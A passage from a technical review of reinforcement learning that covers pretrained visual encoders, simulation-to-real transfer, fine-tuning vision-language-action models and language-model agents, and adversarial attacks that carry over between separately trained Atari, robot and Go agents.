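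Without the action-contrastive loss, the critic can mostly ignore the image. In a successful demonstration, a raised, closed gripper always holds the cup, so the arm's position alone shows how far the task has progressed. Hung and colleagues call this the *proprioception shortcut*. With this shortcut, the encoder learns little, and the critic will be wrong when the gripper rises without the cup.

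They measured the shortcut by taking two moments from the demonstrations and swapping either the proprioception or the image features between them. A score of 1 means the critic's estimate moves all the way to its value at the other moment, and 0 means it doesn't move. A standard critic trained without the action-contrastive loss scored 0.90 for proprioception and 0.09 for the image. With VRP, the scores were 0.35 for proprioception and 0.53 for the image.

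After pretraining, they copy the encoder and the first layer of the critic, which combines image features, proprioception and action. They discard the critic's other layers, the actor and the imitation policy. The new agent then learns with EXPO, an algorithm in which one policy proposes actions, a second makes small changes to them, and the agent takes the candidate with the highest Q-value.

They tested the method on 3 simulated tasks from the robomimic benchmark and 15 from RLBench, with three seeds each. VRP raised the average final success rate from 81.0% to 91.7%. DINOv2 did about as well as random initialisation or worse, as did an encoder trained by imitation and a *time-contrastive* encoder, which learns to give similar features to frames close together in a video.

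The paper's main speed-up figure is 2.08 times. For each task, Hung and colleagues took 400 success rates up to the final rate of the agent trained from scratch. They divided the number of steps that agent needed to reach each rate by the number VRP needed, and averaged the ratios. They then took the geometric mean over the 18 tasks. This method avoids choosing a single threshold and limits the effect of one extreme task. However, it leaves out any success rates that VRP never reached, which can only raise the figure. It also ignores VRP's advantage above the other agent's final success rate.

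The figure measures environment steps, and pretraining needs none beyond the demonstrations, which every agent in the comparison had. But pretraining takes 1.5 million critic updates, while the whole reinforcement learning run takes between 1 and 6 million, depending on the task. Halving the shortest runs would save only about 0.5 million updates, so VRP uses more computation than it saves on those tasks. The reduction in environment steps could still make it worthwhile on a physical robot.

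### How much of the gain comes from the encoder

In Hung and colleagues' experiments with EXPO, copying the encoder but starting the first critic layer from random weights gave an average final success rate of 91% on robomimic, the same as training from scratch. Copying both gave 98%. The imitation, time-contrastive and DINOv2 agents had no pretrained critic layer to copy, so comparing them with VRP does not fully isolate the effect of the encoder. But copying a pretrained critic layer does not guarantee an improvement, since an agent pretrained with EXPO's own losses also received one and finished slightly below training from scratch on robomimic. A useful next test would combine VRP's critic layer with a random encoder.

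The PPO experiments are a cleaner test because only the encoder is transferred. The table gives final success rates on the three robomimic tasks, and separately on the hardest one, fitting a square nut onto a peg. It also gives the R² for predicting the nut's orientation relative to the gripper from each encoder's features with a single linear layer, where 1 is perfect.

| Starting encoder | Orientation, R² | Success on the nut task | Average success |
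|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.45 | 64.2% | 86.4% |
| Time-contrastive | 0.60 | 75.4% | 89.6% |
| DINOv2 | 0.60 | 81.3% | 90.6% |
| Imitation | 0.50 | 86.7% | 94.0% |
| EXPO's own losses | – | 90.4% | 95.7% |
| VRP | 0.81 | 93.8% | 96.8% |

Every pretrained encoder beat random initialisation here, which contradicts the idea that only value-based pretraining helps. Almost all of VRP's gain came from the nut task, where the standard error for random initialisation was 16.5 points. VRP's lead of about one point over EXPO's own losses could easily be due to chance. Hung and colleagues suggest that imitation features help PPO because its policy loss also trains the encoder, whereas in EXPO only the critic's loss does.

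DINOv2 may have been at a disadvantage because it received images of 84 × 84 pixels, which it divides into only 6 × 6 patches, and because part of its output was an average over all the patches. Averaging discards information about where things are. In *HIVE-Bench*, replacing the patch features with their average lowered success in 23 of 24 comparisons, though those comparisons used frozen encoders and imitation learning.

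All of these tests took place in simulation. VRP also trains a separate encoder for each task from that task's successful demonstrations, so developers can't yet train one encoder and reuse it for many target tasks. Hung and colleagues did not test VRP with failed or mixed-quality demonstrations, or with large pretrained models such as VLAs.

### Which encoders speed up learning

The most useful features seem to contain the exact position and orientation of the objects that matter for the task. Hu and colleagues trained a linear layer on each frozen encoder to predict the true state of a simulated kitchen. Encoders with lower prediction error tended to produce better policies when trained by behaviour cloning (the correlation between error and performance was −0.78). Parisi and colleagues found that early layers, which preserve fine detail, were better for precise movements, and later layers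 were better for navigation. VRP's gains were also largest on precise tasks such as inserting a USB stick.

Besides capturing position and orientation, the features have to suit whatever the agent learns from them. A critic needs features that separate good actions from bad ones, and a model-based agent needs features that predict reward. The imitation encoder predicted the nut's orientation less well than DINOv2 or the time-contrastive encoder, yet it led to higher success with PPO. R3M, an encoder trained on videos of people, was the best of Hu and colleagues' 14 encoders for behaviour cloning, but second worst when they used its features to compute the reward.

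An encoder's ability to classify photographs predicts its robustness better than it predicts learning speed. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, encoders that could still classify photographs after fine-tuning performed best when scenes changed (correlations of 0.92 and 0.86), but none of them reliably sped up learning. A developer who wants faster training on one fixed task should probably pretrain on that task's demonstrations and rewards. The evidence comes mainly from Hung and colleagues' 18 simulated tasks, and even there the critic's first layer had to be transferred with the encoder.

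## Starting from a simulator or a pretrained foundation model

A pretrained encoder supplies only the part of an agent that processes images. Developers can also start from a complete policy trained in a simulator or on recordings of many robots doing many tasks. Agents built on language models start from a model already trained on an enormous amount of text. Researchers rarely train the same agent from random weights for comparison, so most of the savings they report are relative to another pretrained agent. Some papers give only the hours of training, which isn't enough to calculate a speed-up.

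### The gap between simulated and real dynamics

A simulator can run thousands of copies of a robot at once, and a simulated arm can hit the table without breaking anything. But the simulated physics is only approximate. *SLAC* (Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín, 2025) lists sponges, marker ink and poured water among the things simulators still model badly. Matching a simulator to one real scene can take months of tuning, and developers often have to repeat the work for a new task. A policy learns to rely on whatever the simulated physics allows. If the simulated cup has too much friction, the arm learns a grip too light to hold the real cup.

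*What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala et al., 2026) studied the gap between simulation and reality in more than 100 training runs on three physical robots. A Franka arm had to lift a cube using camera images, a four-legged Unitree Go1 had to follow joystick commands, and a fast remote-controlled car had to park at a given spot. All three policies solved their tasks in simulation but did worse in reality. The arm found the cube but often failed to lift it, and the car, whose tyre friction is hard to model, overshot its target.

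*Domain randomisation* reduces the gap by training the policy in many versions of the simulator with different settings. For the Franka arm, the team varied the lighting, camera position, floor colour and image brightness. In the cup example, a developer could give each version a different friction. A light grip would then fail in some versions, and a firmer one would earn a higher average return.

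The number of randomised simulator copies used in training affects how well a policy transfers. As and colleagues trained one policy for the Go1 in 128 copies and another in 8,192, and the two scored about the same in simulation. On the real robot, the policy from 128 copies was less stable and earned much less reward, while the other walked well without further training. For the main experiments, the team deliberately narrowed the range of speeds in the simulator so that the Go1 would still have something to learn. Walking is a favourable case because simulators model it fairly accurately. Randomisation helps less when the simulator lacks the relevant physics altogether. If it models a sponge as a rigid block, for example, changing the friction won't make the block compress.

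### Continuing to train on the real robot

Fine-tuning the policy on the real robot can destroy what it learned in simulation. The critic's value estimates are based on simulated dynamics, so some of them are too high on the real robot. The actor shifts towards the overrated actions, which lead to states even less like the critic's training data, where its errors are larger.

As and colleagues analyse this spiral by asking how far an update to the actor deviates from the one that an accurate critic would have produced. Near the point where the critic would settle, the deviation is at most

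β · c · qᴹ · e

Here e is the critic's error when training resumes, q is the share of the error that remains after each critic update, M is the number of critic updates for each actor update, β is the actor's learning rate, and c measures how sensitive the actor is to the critic. If q is 0.9, 12% of the error remains after 20 critic updates. The team therefore updated the actor once every 20 critic updates, at a very low learning rate. When they updated both networks equally often and with the same learning rate, the policy did not improve on any of the three robots.

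They also tested two ways of filling the replay buffer. The first reused data from earlier runs on the real robot. Each new run drew half its training data from the old runs at the start, then gradually switched to new data only. The second let the simulator-trained policy act for a few episodes without changing it, so that the critic had some real experience to learn from when updates began.

| Robot | Policy straight from the simulator | Data kept from earlier real runs | Buffer refilled by the initial policy |
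|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm | Reaches the cube, often fails to lift it | Faster learning | 20 episodes, but learning succeeded without them |
| Unitree Go1 | Walks with poor stability | Faster learning | 5 episodes; without them, performance dropped noticeably |
| Race car | Overshoots the parking spot | Faster learning | 5 episodes; without them, performance dropped noticeably |

Keeping the simulator's data also helped, although it describes the wrong dynamics. The team phased it out of training over the first five episodes, so the data stabilized the critic early on without biasing it for long.

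After about ten minutes, including resets and data transfer, the Franka arm lifted the cube almost every time. We can't calculate a speed-up from this figure because the team didn't train a robot from scratch, which they considered unsafe and slow. The fourth run in each series also benefited from the data of three earlier runs. Reusing that data saves time overall only if the laboratory needed the earlier runs anyway, for instance to tune its settings.

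Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SimLauncher*, do give a baseline. They built a simulated copy of each real scene and trained a policy in it. Instead of fine-tuning this policy on the real robot, they used it to supply the new agent with recorded successes, from both the simulator and the real robot, and to suggest actions during practice. The agent chose between the suggestion and its own action, usually taking the one with the higher Q-value. The two baseline methods, RLPD and IBRL, learned from 20 human demonstrations, and IBRL also took suggestions from a policy that imitated them. The table gives success rates at the moment when SimLauncher first succeeded in all 20 test attempts:

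| Task | Real training time | SimLauncher | IBRL | RLPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a banana on a scale | 37.5 minutes | 100% | 58% | 20% |
| Putting toast in a toaster | 41.8 minutes | 100% | 53% | 47% |
| Lifting a can with a robot hand | 20.0 minutes | 100% | 82% | 65% |

The differences are large, but the comparison favours SimLauncher because it is made at the moment SimLauncher passed its test. A policy with a true success rate of 90% succeeds in all 20 test attempts about 12% of the time, so SimLauncher's result partly reflects luck that the other methods' results don't share. The table also doesn't show how long the baselines would have needed to reach 100%, so it gives no speed-up ratio. The times reported in minutes exclude building the simulated scenes and training in them.

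A crude simulator can still be useful if the robot learns general movements in it instead of the task. Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín had a two-armed mobile robot practise in a simulator without any task reward. It learned a set of commands Z₁, Z₂ and so on, each meant to control one aspect of the scene, such as the robot's position or its contact with a table. Training maximised

Σᵢ [I(Sᵢ; Zᵢ) − λ · I(S₋ᵢ; Zᵢ)]

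where I is the *mutual information*, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, Sᵢ is the aspect that command i should control, and S₋ᵢ is everything else. A separate reward discouraged dangerous movements. On the real robot, a new policy then learned which commands to give. It mastered tasks involving a lot of physical contact in under an hour and without demonstrations. Because this policy learns only from real rewards, it can compensate if a command works slightly differently than it did in the simulator.

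Training in simulation also helps policies that learn only by imitation. In *Pre-training Visual Dexterity in Simulation* (2026), policies pretrained in a simulator and fine-tuned on one to two hours of real demonstrations got further in all five tasks than the same network trained on the real demonstrations alone. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) used 32 to 256 real demonstrations to teach a robot arm to move a chess king. The starting point was either π0.5, a released vision-language-action model (VLA), or π0.5 further trained on 10,000 simulated demonstrations. The simulator-trained version did better in all five comparisons, and the gap was largest when real data was scarce. These results measure savings in demonstrations, which can't be converted into steps of reinforcement learning.

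### Building a robot foundation model

A VLA begins as a vision-language model, which takes an image and some text and predicts the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. In OpenVLA, as described in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), two image encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2, turn the camera image into a series of visual tokens. Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, takes these tokens and the instruction as input.

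OpenVLA makes a language model output movements by dividing the usual range of each movement into 256 equal bins and replacing the 256 least-used tokens in the vocabulary with these bins. If the arm normally moves between −1 and +1 centimetres sideways per step, a movement of +0.3 centimetres falls into bin 166, counting from 0, and the model outputs the token for that bin as it would a word. Training uses the ordinary language-model loss on recorded demonstrations, so it is behaviour cloning with a very large pretrained network.

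Newer models often handle movement differently. In π0.6, as described in *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026), a separate module refines random numbers step by step into a sequence of 50 actions, enough for one second of movement. This makes control smoother but reinforcement learning harder, because many standard algorithms need the probability of each action, which the module doesn't directly provide.

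### Improving it by reinforcement learning

OpenVLA provides the action probabilities that PPO needs, and Liu and colleagues used PPO to train it. They used the whole model as the actor and added a small critic that takes the model's internal features as input. A critic with its own large network did about as well but trained 35% slower and used 83% more memory. They also used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. An attacker with a copy of the original model therefore knows almost all of the finished agent's weights.

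The released OpenVLA performed poorly on a simulated task of picking up objects and placing them in containers. When it was first fine-tuned on 140 demonstrations, PPO converged in about half as many steps as it did from the released model. Both versions reached similar final returns. The experiment used two random seeds, and because both versions started from a pretrained VLA, it does not measure how much time OpenVLA's own pretraining saved.

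More imitation training doesn't always give reinforcement learning a better starting point. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov, 2026) starts from the same model, already fine-tuned on the 140 demonstrations, trains an imitation policy on 2,000 more, and compares several ways of using that policy. In the table, "changed conditions" include new objects, backgrounds and instructions. The last column covers only changes in positions and movement, such as an object that moves during the attempt.

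| Training | Steps of PPO | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions | Changed positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0 | 82% | 62% | 46% |
| PPO | 1 million | 75% | 64% | 67% |
| PPO | 2 million | 92% | 77% | 82% |
| PPO starting from the imitation policy | 1 million | 87% | 69% | 51% |
| PPO with a penalty for departing from it | 1 million | 93% | 77% | 79% |
| PPO with extra imitation of the demonstrations | 1 million | 91% | 74% | 74% |

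Starting from the imitation policy gave a jumpstart, but the agent then improved slowly. When positions changed, it did 16 points worse than PPO without the extra demonstrations, a case of negative transfer. Poyarkov and colleagues suggest that the added weights had fitted the demonstrations so closely that they were hard for PPO to change. The penalty, which uses the same idea as kickstarting, worked better. It was applied at full strength for the first 100,000 steps and not at all after 300,000. With it, PPO matched in one million steps what otherwise took two million. This comparison again does not count the extra demonstrations, and most results come from two training runs.

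An imitation term can also keep training from failing completely. In *VLA Model Post-Training via Action-Chunked PPO and Self Behavior Cloning* (2025), plain PPO collapsed on about half of the simulated tasks. When the agent also imitated demonstrations from a store that began with ten, its average success rate was 93%. Supervised training alone reached 70% with ten demonstrations and 89% with a hundred. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) also adds a supervised loss on real-world data to reinforcement learning.

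The choice of demonstration data also affects later training time. People who steer robots by hand tend to move slowly, so *SpeedAug* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2025) sped up recorded demonstrations by random factors before pretraining a policy on them, then used reinforcement learning to make the policy faster and more reliable. The policy needed 9.3 million steps to learn to place a square nut on a peg in half the original time with 97% success, compared with 19 million after pretraining on the original recordings. On a kitchen task it needed 13 million instead of 28 million. Both policies were pretrained, so these roughly twofold speed-ups come from better source data. The paper's separate figure of 1.8 times measures how many objects a real robot handled in a given time, not how fast it learned.

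Longer reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee a better agent. In *FluxVLA Engine* (2026), the SmolVLA model succeeded in 66.2% of attempts on ten tasks after supervised training, 76.2% after 40 rounds of PPO and 74.2% after 60. Each figure comes from 500 attempts, so the small decline could be due to chance.

### Minutes of practice on real robots

PPO discards its experience after each update, so a physical robot must keep collecting more. *EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) instead uses EXPO, the algorithm from the encoder experiments, which can reuse old experience. The VLA π0.5 generates eight short sequences of actions, and the robot chooses among these and eight corrected versions. A person can take over when the robot goes wrong. On eight tasks, including flipping a toy egg and potting a pool ball, the robot succeeded in all 30 of 30 attempts after an average of 19.1 minutes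 of practice.

On four tasks, they compared it with HIL-SERL, which also allows human corrections but trains a small policy without a VLA:

| Task | VLA with imitation only | HIL-SERL | HIL-SERL with more practice | EXPO-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egg flip | 16/30 | 13/30 | – | 30/30 |
| Cube pick | 22/30 | 0/30 | 27/30 | 30/30 |
| Pool shot | 23/30 | 1/30 | 13/30 | 30/30 |
| Flower insertion | 14/30 | 8/30 | – | 30/30 |

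This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pretrained VLA, because the two systems also use different learning algorithms and, according to Xu and colleagues, HIL-SERL's image encoder is pretrained too. A better test is EXPO-FT without the pretrained VLA, which also reached 30 out of 30, but more slowly. Pretraining therefore shortened the practice, though Dong and colleagues don't quantify by how much, and this robot could have learned without it.

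The 19.1 minutes leave out the 10 to 40 demonstrations that a person recorded for each task. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the preparation was longer than much of the practice itself. They collected one to ten hours of demonstrations per task, followed by 15 minutes to five hours of reinforcement learning. They froze π0.6 after fine-tuning it on the demonstrations and compressed its internal features into a short list of numbers, the "RL token". A small actor receives this list together with the VLA's proposed actions ã, and learns to minimise

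−Q(x, a) + β · ‖a − ã‖²

where x combines the list with the robot's own joint or gripper positions. The first term favours actions with high Q-values and the second keeps them close to the VLA's proposal. At first the actor could satisfy this by copying the proposal, so the proposal is hidden from it in a random part of the training data. On the hardest task, driving in a small screw, success rose from 20% to 65%.

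Replacing the RL token with features from an ordinary image encoder halved the number of successful cable insertions per ten minutes, so the VLA's features provided more than general visual information. The paper's headline figure of three times faster again refers to the speed of the robot's movements. Xu and colleagues report that five minutes of recorded practice on the cable task took about 40 minutes in the laboratory.

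### Warm starts for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by writing commands, for example to search a shop, click a button or change a flight booking, and often receives a reward only if the whole task succeeds. A network with random weights would almost never earn that reward, because its chance of writing a given ten-token command from a vocabulary of 50,000 is about one in 10⁴⁷. Reinforcement learning therefore starts from a pretrained model, and no practical experiment could measure the speed-up over random weights.

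Even a pretrained model may succeed too rarely to learn. Many developers use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same task several times and training favours the attempts that did better than the group's average. If every attempt fails, none is better than average, and the model learns nothing from the task. With 16 attempts per group, only 1.6% of groups contain a success when the model's success rate is 0.1%, compared with 56% when it is 5%.

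A *warm start*, which some papers call a cold start, is supervised training done before reinforcement learning to raise this rate. It can be short. In *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), a model that turns business problems into mathematical ones received 25 updates on 1,410 checked examples, 405 of them from problems on which the original model had zero accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of agents that search for and combine information, found that about half of the papers skipped this stage. The others reported faster and more stable learning, but the best amount of supervised training remains an open question.

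Supervised training on narrow data can make a model worse. *VisionThink* (2025) tested warm starts with 2,000 and 8,000 examples on Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model. Both lowered the model's performance, and it was still behind after reinforcement learning. The paper attributes this to the data, which was less varied than the model's original training data.

*Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared two warm starts for a 4-billion-parameter model that handles airline and retail customers. One was *expert distillation*, which here means imitating a larger model's successful conversations. In the other, the small model first attempted the tasks, and the larger model, which could see the correct solutions, explained each mistake and wrote a better action. The small model then learned to produce the explanation and the correction. Before any reinforcement learning,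 the original model solved 47.8% of held-out tasks, the distilled one 53.3% and the one trained on critiques 60.3%.

All three versions were then trained with GRPO for 300 steps. The critique-trained model matched the original model's best held-out result after about 60 steps and outperformed both alternatives by around 5%. The speed-up was fivefold if the original model peaked at step 300, or about threefold if it peaked at step 200. Neither figure includes the 16 attempts at every training task, the larger model's comments on every turn or the supervised training. The test covers only one model and one set of tasks.

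The distilled model earned more reward than the original during training, but its success on held-out tasks fell back to the original's level. Zeng and colleagues suspect that it had memorised patterns from the expert's solutions to the training tasks, and that reinforcement learning on the same tasks strengthened those patterns. A developer watching only the training reward would have concluded that the warm start had worked.

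Expert distillation failed more visibly in a simulated online shop, even before reinforcement learning began. It lowered the success rates of three small models from 24–43% to 15–19%, although the expert was better at the task than all three. The models had learned to search for products as the expert did but not when to stop, so they kept searching until they ran out of turns.

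## Attacks that carry over between agents trained separately

Agents that share no weights often fail on the same inputs. The rate of these shared failures is the baseline for judging whether a weakness was inherited.

### How a small change flips an action

Suppose a Pong agent has to move its paddle up or down, and g(x) = Q(x, up) − Q(x, down) is the lead that "up" has for image x. For small changes η to the image, g is roughly linear:

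g(x + η) ≈ g(x) + w · η

Each entry of w measures how strongly one pixel affects the lead. An attacker who may change each pixel by at most ε does the most damage by changing every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers g, which reduces the lead by ε · Σ|wᵢ|. This is the *fast gradient sign method*. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) applied it to Atari agents.

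Their agents received four grey frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers between 0 and 1. If every entry of w has a size of 0.01 and ε is 0.001, the change to each pixel lowers the lead by only 0.00001, but together the changes lower it by 0.28. An agent that preferred "up" by 0.2 now moves down. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and their typical total is 0.00001 × √28,224, or 0.0017, which is 168 times smaller. Random noise of equal size is a useful control, like the blank patch in the tests on OpenVLA.

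Errors also add up over an episode, as they do in behaviour cloning. If a robot arm needs 100 correct movements in a row and an attack has a 2% chance of spoiling each one, the arm succeeds only 13% of the time. Many wrong actions are harmless, though, because the agent can correct them a moment later. Counting changed actions can therefore overstate an attack's effect, and the drop in score is a better measure.

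With full access to the network, Huang and colleagues often cut an agent's score by half or more at ε = 0.001. This change is smaller than the step between two brightness levels in an ordinary image file, so saving the image would erase it. The attacker would have to alter the input values inside the program, just before they reach the network.

### Atari agents with different random seeds

To test whether attacks carry over, Huang and colleagues trained agents on four games with three algorithms, DQN, TRPO and A3C. For each combination of game and algorithm, they trained five agents from different random starting weights and kept up to three of the best. They then computed perturbations on one agent, the surrogate model, and applied them to another agent playing the same game.

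Attacks were strongest when the attacker had full access to the target agent. They were weaker when crafted on a surrogate agent that differed from the target only in its random seed, and weaker still when the surrogate was trained with a different algorithm. Even then, they lowered scores considerably in most games, especially at larger values of ε, the limit on perturbation size.

The linear example suggests that attacks often carry over because two networks need to agree only slightly for an attack on one to affect the other. Suppose the surrogate gives the right direction of change for only 60% of the pixels, compared with 50% by chance. The wrong 40% cancel an equal share of the correct ones, leaving a fifth of the full effect. In the example, that is a fall of 0.056, over 30 times the effect of random noise.

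Huang and colleagues compared these scores with scores on clean images, but not with scores under random noise. This omission probably matters little for the tiniest changes, but it matters more for a version of the attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. That version carried over between algorithms almost as well as it worked with full access. In Pong, it added a fake ball below the real one. A fake ball might mislead any player, so two agents that both fall for it do not necessarily have the same flaw.

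Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, also used Pong. At intervals during a DQN's training, they drew 100 game situations from its memory and altered each so that the network would choose a different action. More than 70% of these alterations also affected a second Q-network.

This figure is weak evidence about separately trained agents, because the second network had a similar design and learned from the same stored experience. It also measures effects on single decisions instead of lost points, and has no random-noise comparison. That comparison would have been useful because the DQN needed about 1.5 million steps to win half its games. Earlier in training, it may have rated its three actions almost equally. If so, nearly any disturbance could have changed its choice.

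Behzadan and Munir then used carry-over to attack an agent while it was still learning. They trained a replica on the agent's observations, computed perturbations on the replica and added them to the images the agent learned from. The agent's results soon fell below those of an undisturbed one and stayed there.

### Robots pushed off balance

Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, changed a simulated robot's physical state instead of its observations. They took a moment from a successful run, shifted the robot's position or speed very slightly, and let the policy continue from there. An attack succeeded if the robot then fell or broke another safety limit. They searched for such states with an optimiser that needs no access to the policy's weights, then started other policies for the same robot from those states.

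Carry-over varied enormously, even for a single robot. These are their results for the Hopper, a one-legged robot, with policies trained by three standard algorithms:

| Algorithm whose policy failed first | Algorithm whose policy they tested next | Share of states where it also failed |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | A2C | 98% |
| TRPO | A2C | 97% |
| TRPO | PPO | 23% |
| A2C | PPO | 13% |

The states that defeated PPO nearly always defeated A2C, but the reverse was rare. The similarity between the two policies cannot explain this difference, since similarity is the same in both directions. A2C may be less stable than PPO.

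Random shifts of the same maximum size made the A2C policy fail in 1.29% of trials, so 98% is far above chance. However, those trials started from states in A2C's own runs. PPO may hop differently, and A2C might fall if it took over in the middle of a PPO hop, even without a shift. Starting A2C from PPO's unshifted states would test this.

Another possibility is that the robot was already in a state where it would fall whichever policy controlled it. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that such states may exist, but these states seem uncommon, since the robot stayed safe in 97.8% of the attacks on the PPO policy when a detector could hand control to a backup policy.

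### Perturbations from a different game

The most surprising results come from Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, where the surrogate and the attacked agent played different Atari games. Korkmaz computed a perturbation from a single frame of one game, then added the same pattern to every frame of another. The measure of damage was

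impact = (S_max − S) / (S_max − S_min)

where S is the score under attack, S_max the normal score and S_min the score from always choosing the worst action. An impact of 0 means no damage and 1 means the agent might as well have tried to lose.

Korkmaz computed the perturbations with the *Carlini–Wagner* and *elastic-net* methods, and limited them to a size at which random noise had almost no effect. The elastic-net method concentrates the change in fewer pixels.

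| Game attacked | Random noise | Elastic-net, same game | Elastic-net, different game | Carlini–Wagner, different game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Road Runner | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| James Bond | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| Crazy Climber | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Time Pilot | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Pong | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

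Attacks can carry over between games, but how well they do so depends heavily on the attack method. With the elastic-net method, a pattern from a different game did far more harm than noise in all six games, but with the Carlini–Wagner method it did no more harm than noise in three of them.

The noise control is better than any control in the earlier Atari studies, but it matches only the perturbation's overall size, not how the change is distributed across pixels. Noise spreads over the whole image, while an elastic-net pattern concentrates the same total change in fewer pixels, where it may be more disruptive regardless of its origin. Moving the altered pixels to random positions would be a stricter control. Each result also averages ten episodes, which accounts for chance variation during play but not during training.

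A fixed perturbation can do more harm than one computed afresh for every frame. In James Bond, fresh elastic-net perturbations had an impact of 0.10, against 0.61 for a fixed one from the same game. The fresh perturbations pushed the agent towards a different wrong action each time, while the fixed one kept pushing it towards the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough over obstacles. In Crazy Climber, 71% of the changed actions became a single action, and the agent got stuck in a position that almost any other move would have freed it from.

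Korkmaz also attacked agents whose training was meant to make them resistant to small perturbations. A pattern computed on an ordinary Crazy Climber agent had an impact of 0.55 on the resistant Road Runner agent and 0.66 on the resistant Pong agent, compared with 0.02 for noise. On a resistant Bank Heist agent, the impact was 0.24 when the pattern came from a different game and 0.76 when it came from an ordinary Bank Heist agent. An attacker could therefore do serious damage without access to the resistant agent, and sometimes without access to its game.

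### Go programs with the same blind spot

Separately trained agents can also share strategic weaknesses, which an opponent can exploit using only legal moves. KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, learned by playing against itself. It chooses moves using a neural network and a search through possible continuations, and the number of *visits* measures how much it searches. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. During training, this adversary could query KataGo's network but had no access to its weights.

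Their first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which a simple rule prevented. Training against the corrected program produced another attack. The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo often estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until one move before the capture. With 4,096 visits per move, which is enough for superhuman play, KataGo lost 97% of games. With 10 million, which can take more than an hour per move, it still lost 72%.

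The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs, so it must be exploiting a specific flaw. Wang and colleagues also tried simple strategies such as random moves, moves along the edge and mirroring the opponent's moves. These play the same role as random noise in the Atari tests. None worked well once the rule against early passing was in place.

Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%), two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should almost never beat such programs. The adversary was at a disadvantage because its search used KataGo's network to predict the other programs' moves.

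Human players carried the attack over much more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo-based bot on a public server, and also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. Other people have since beaten ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai in the same way. Go programs therefore share the weakness much more widely than the automated attack's low win rates suggest. A test that only replays a finished attack on a new agent can miss a flaw that an adaptive attacker would find.

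### What retraining achieved

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's practice games, initially 0.08%, from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning against versions that used even a modest amount of search. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the improved program.

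Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, repeated the contest with later versions and stronger defences. They also trained an agent of their own through nine rounds, each of which first taught it to resist the latest adversary and then trained a new adversary against it. This table includes the earlier result:

| Program attacked | New attack | Visits per move | Games won by the attack |
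|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Agent after nine rounds | Ring with a very small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |

The "gift" attack exploits a different flaw. It leads KataGo to needlessly give away two stones in a position where a rule against repetition then stops it from recapturing. This attack works less well when KataGo searches more.

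Retraining usually defeated the attacks that the program had practised against. The agent that went through nine rounds beat all of the earlier adversaries, but Tseng and colleagues trained new ones to beat it with a fraction of the computation used to train the agent. To a human player, the new rings differ from the old ones only in minor ways and are no harder to defend against. The programs seem to have learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general principle. Retraining did increase the computation needed for an attack, and one new adversary that beat the nine-round agent in 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096.

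### Shared environments or shared networks

Korkmaz argues that attacks carry over because of the environments agents train in. In this explanation, games contain patterns that help an agent choose good actions but that tiny changes to the image can disturb. Any agent that learns to score well would pick up these patterns, whatever its initial weights or learning algorithm. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that attacks carry over between algorithms on the same game.

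Similar network designs could also explain these results, however. Huang and colleagues used one network design for all three algorithms. Korkmaz reports consistent results for several variants of DQN, but their designs are closely related. The carry-over between games is, if anything, easier to explain by a shared design, since the agents saw different images and pursued different goals. Summarizing the work in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Korkmaz adds that visual similarity between two games did not predict how much damage a perturbation from one did in the other. If the shared patterns came from the games' images, one would expect similar-looking games to share more of them.

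The Go research includes a more direct test. KataGo and most similar programs use *convolutional* networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group of stones is safe that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go agent with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The agent learned only from games against itself, so it could not have picked up the flaw from a convolutional program's games.

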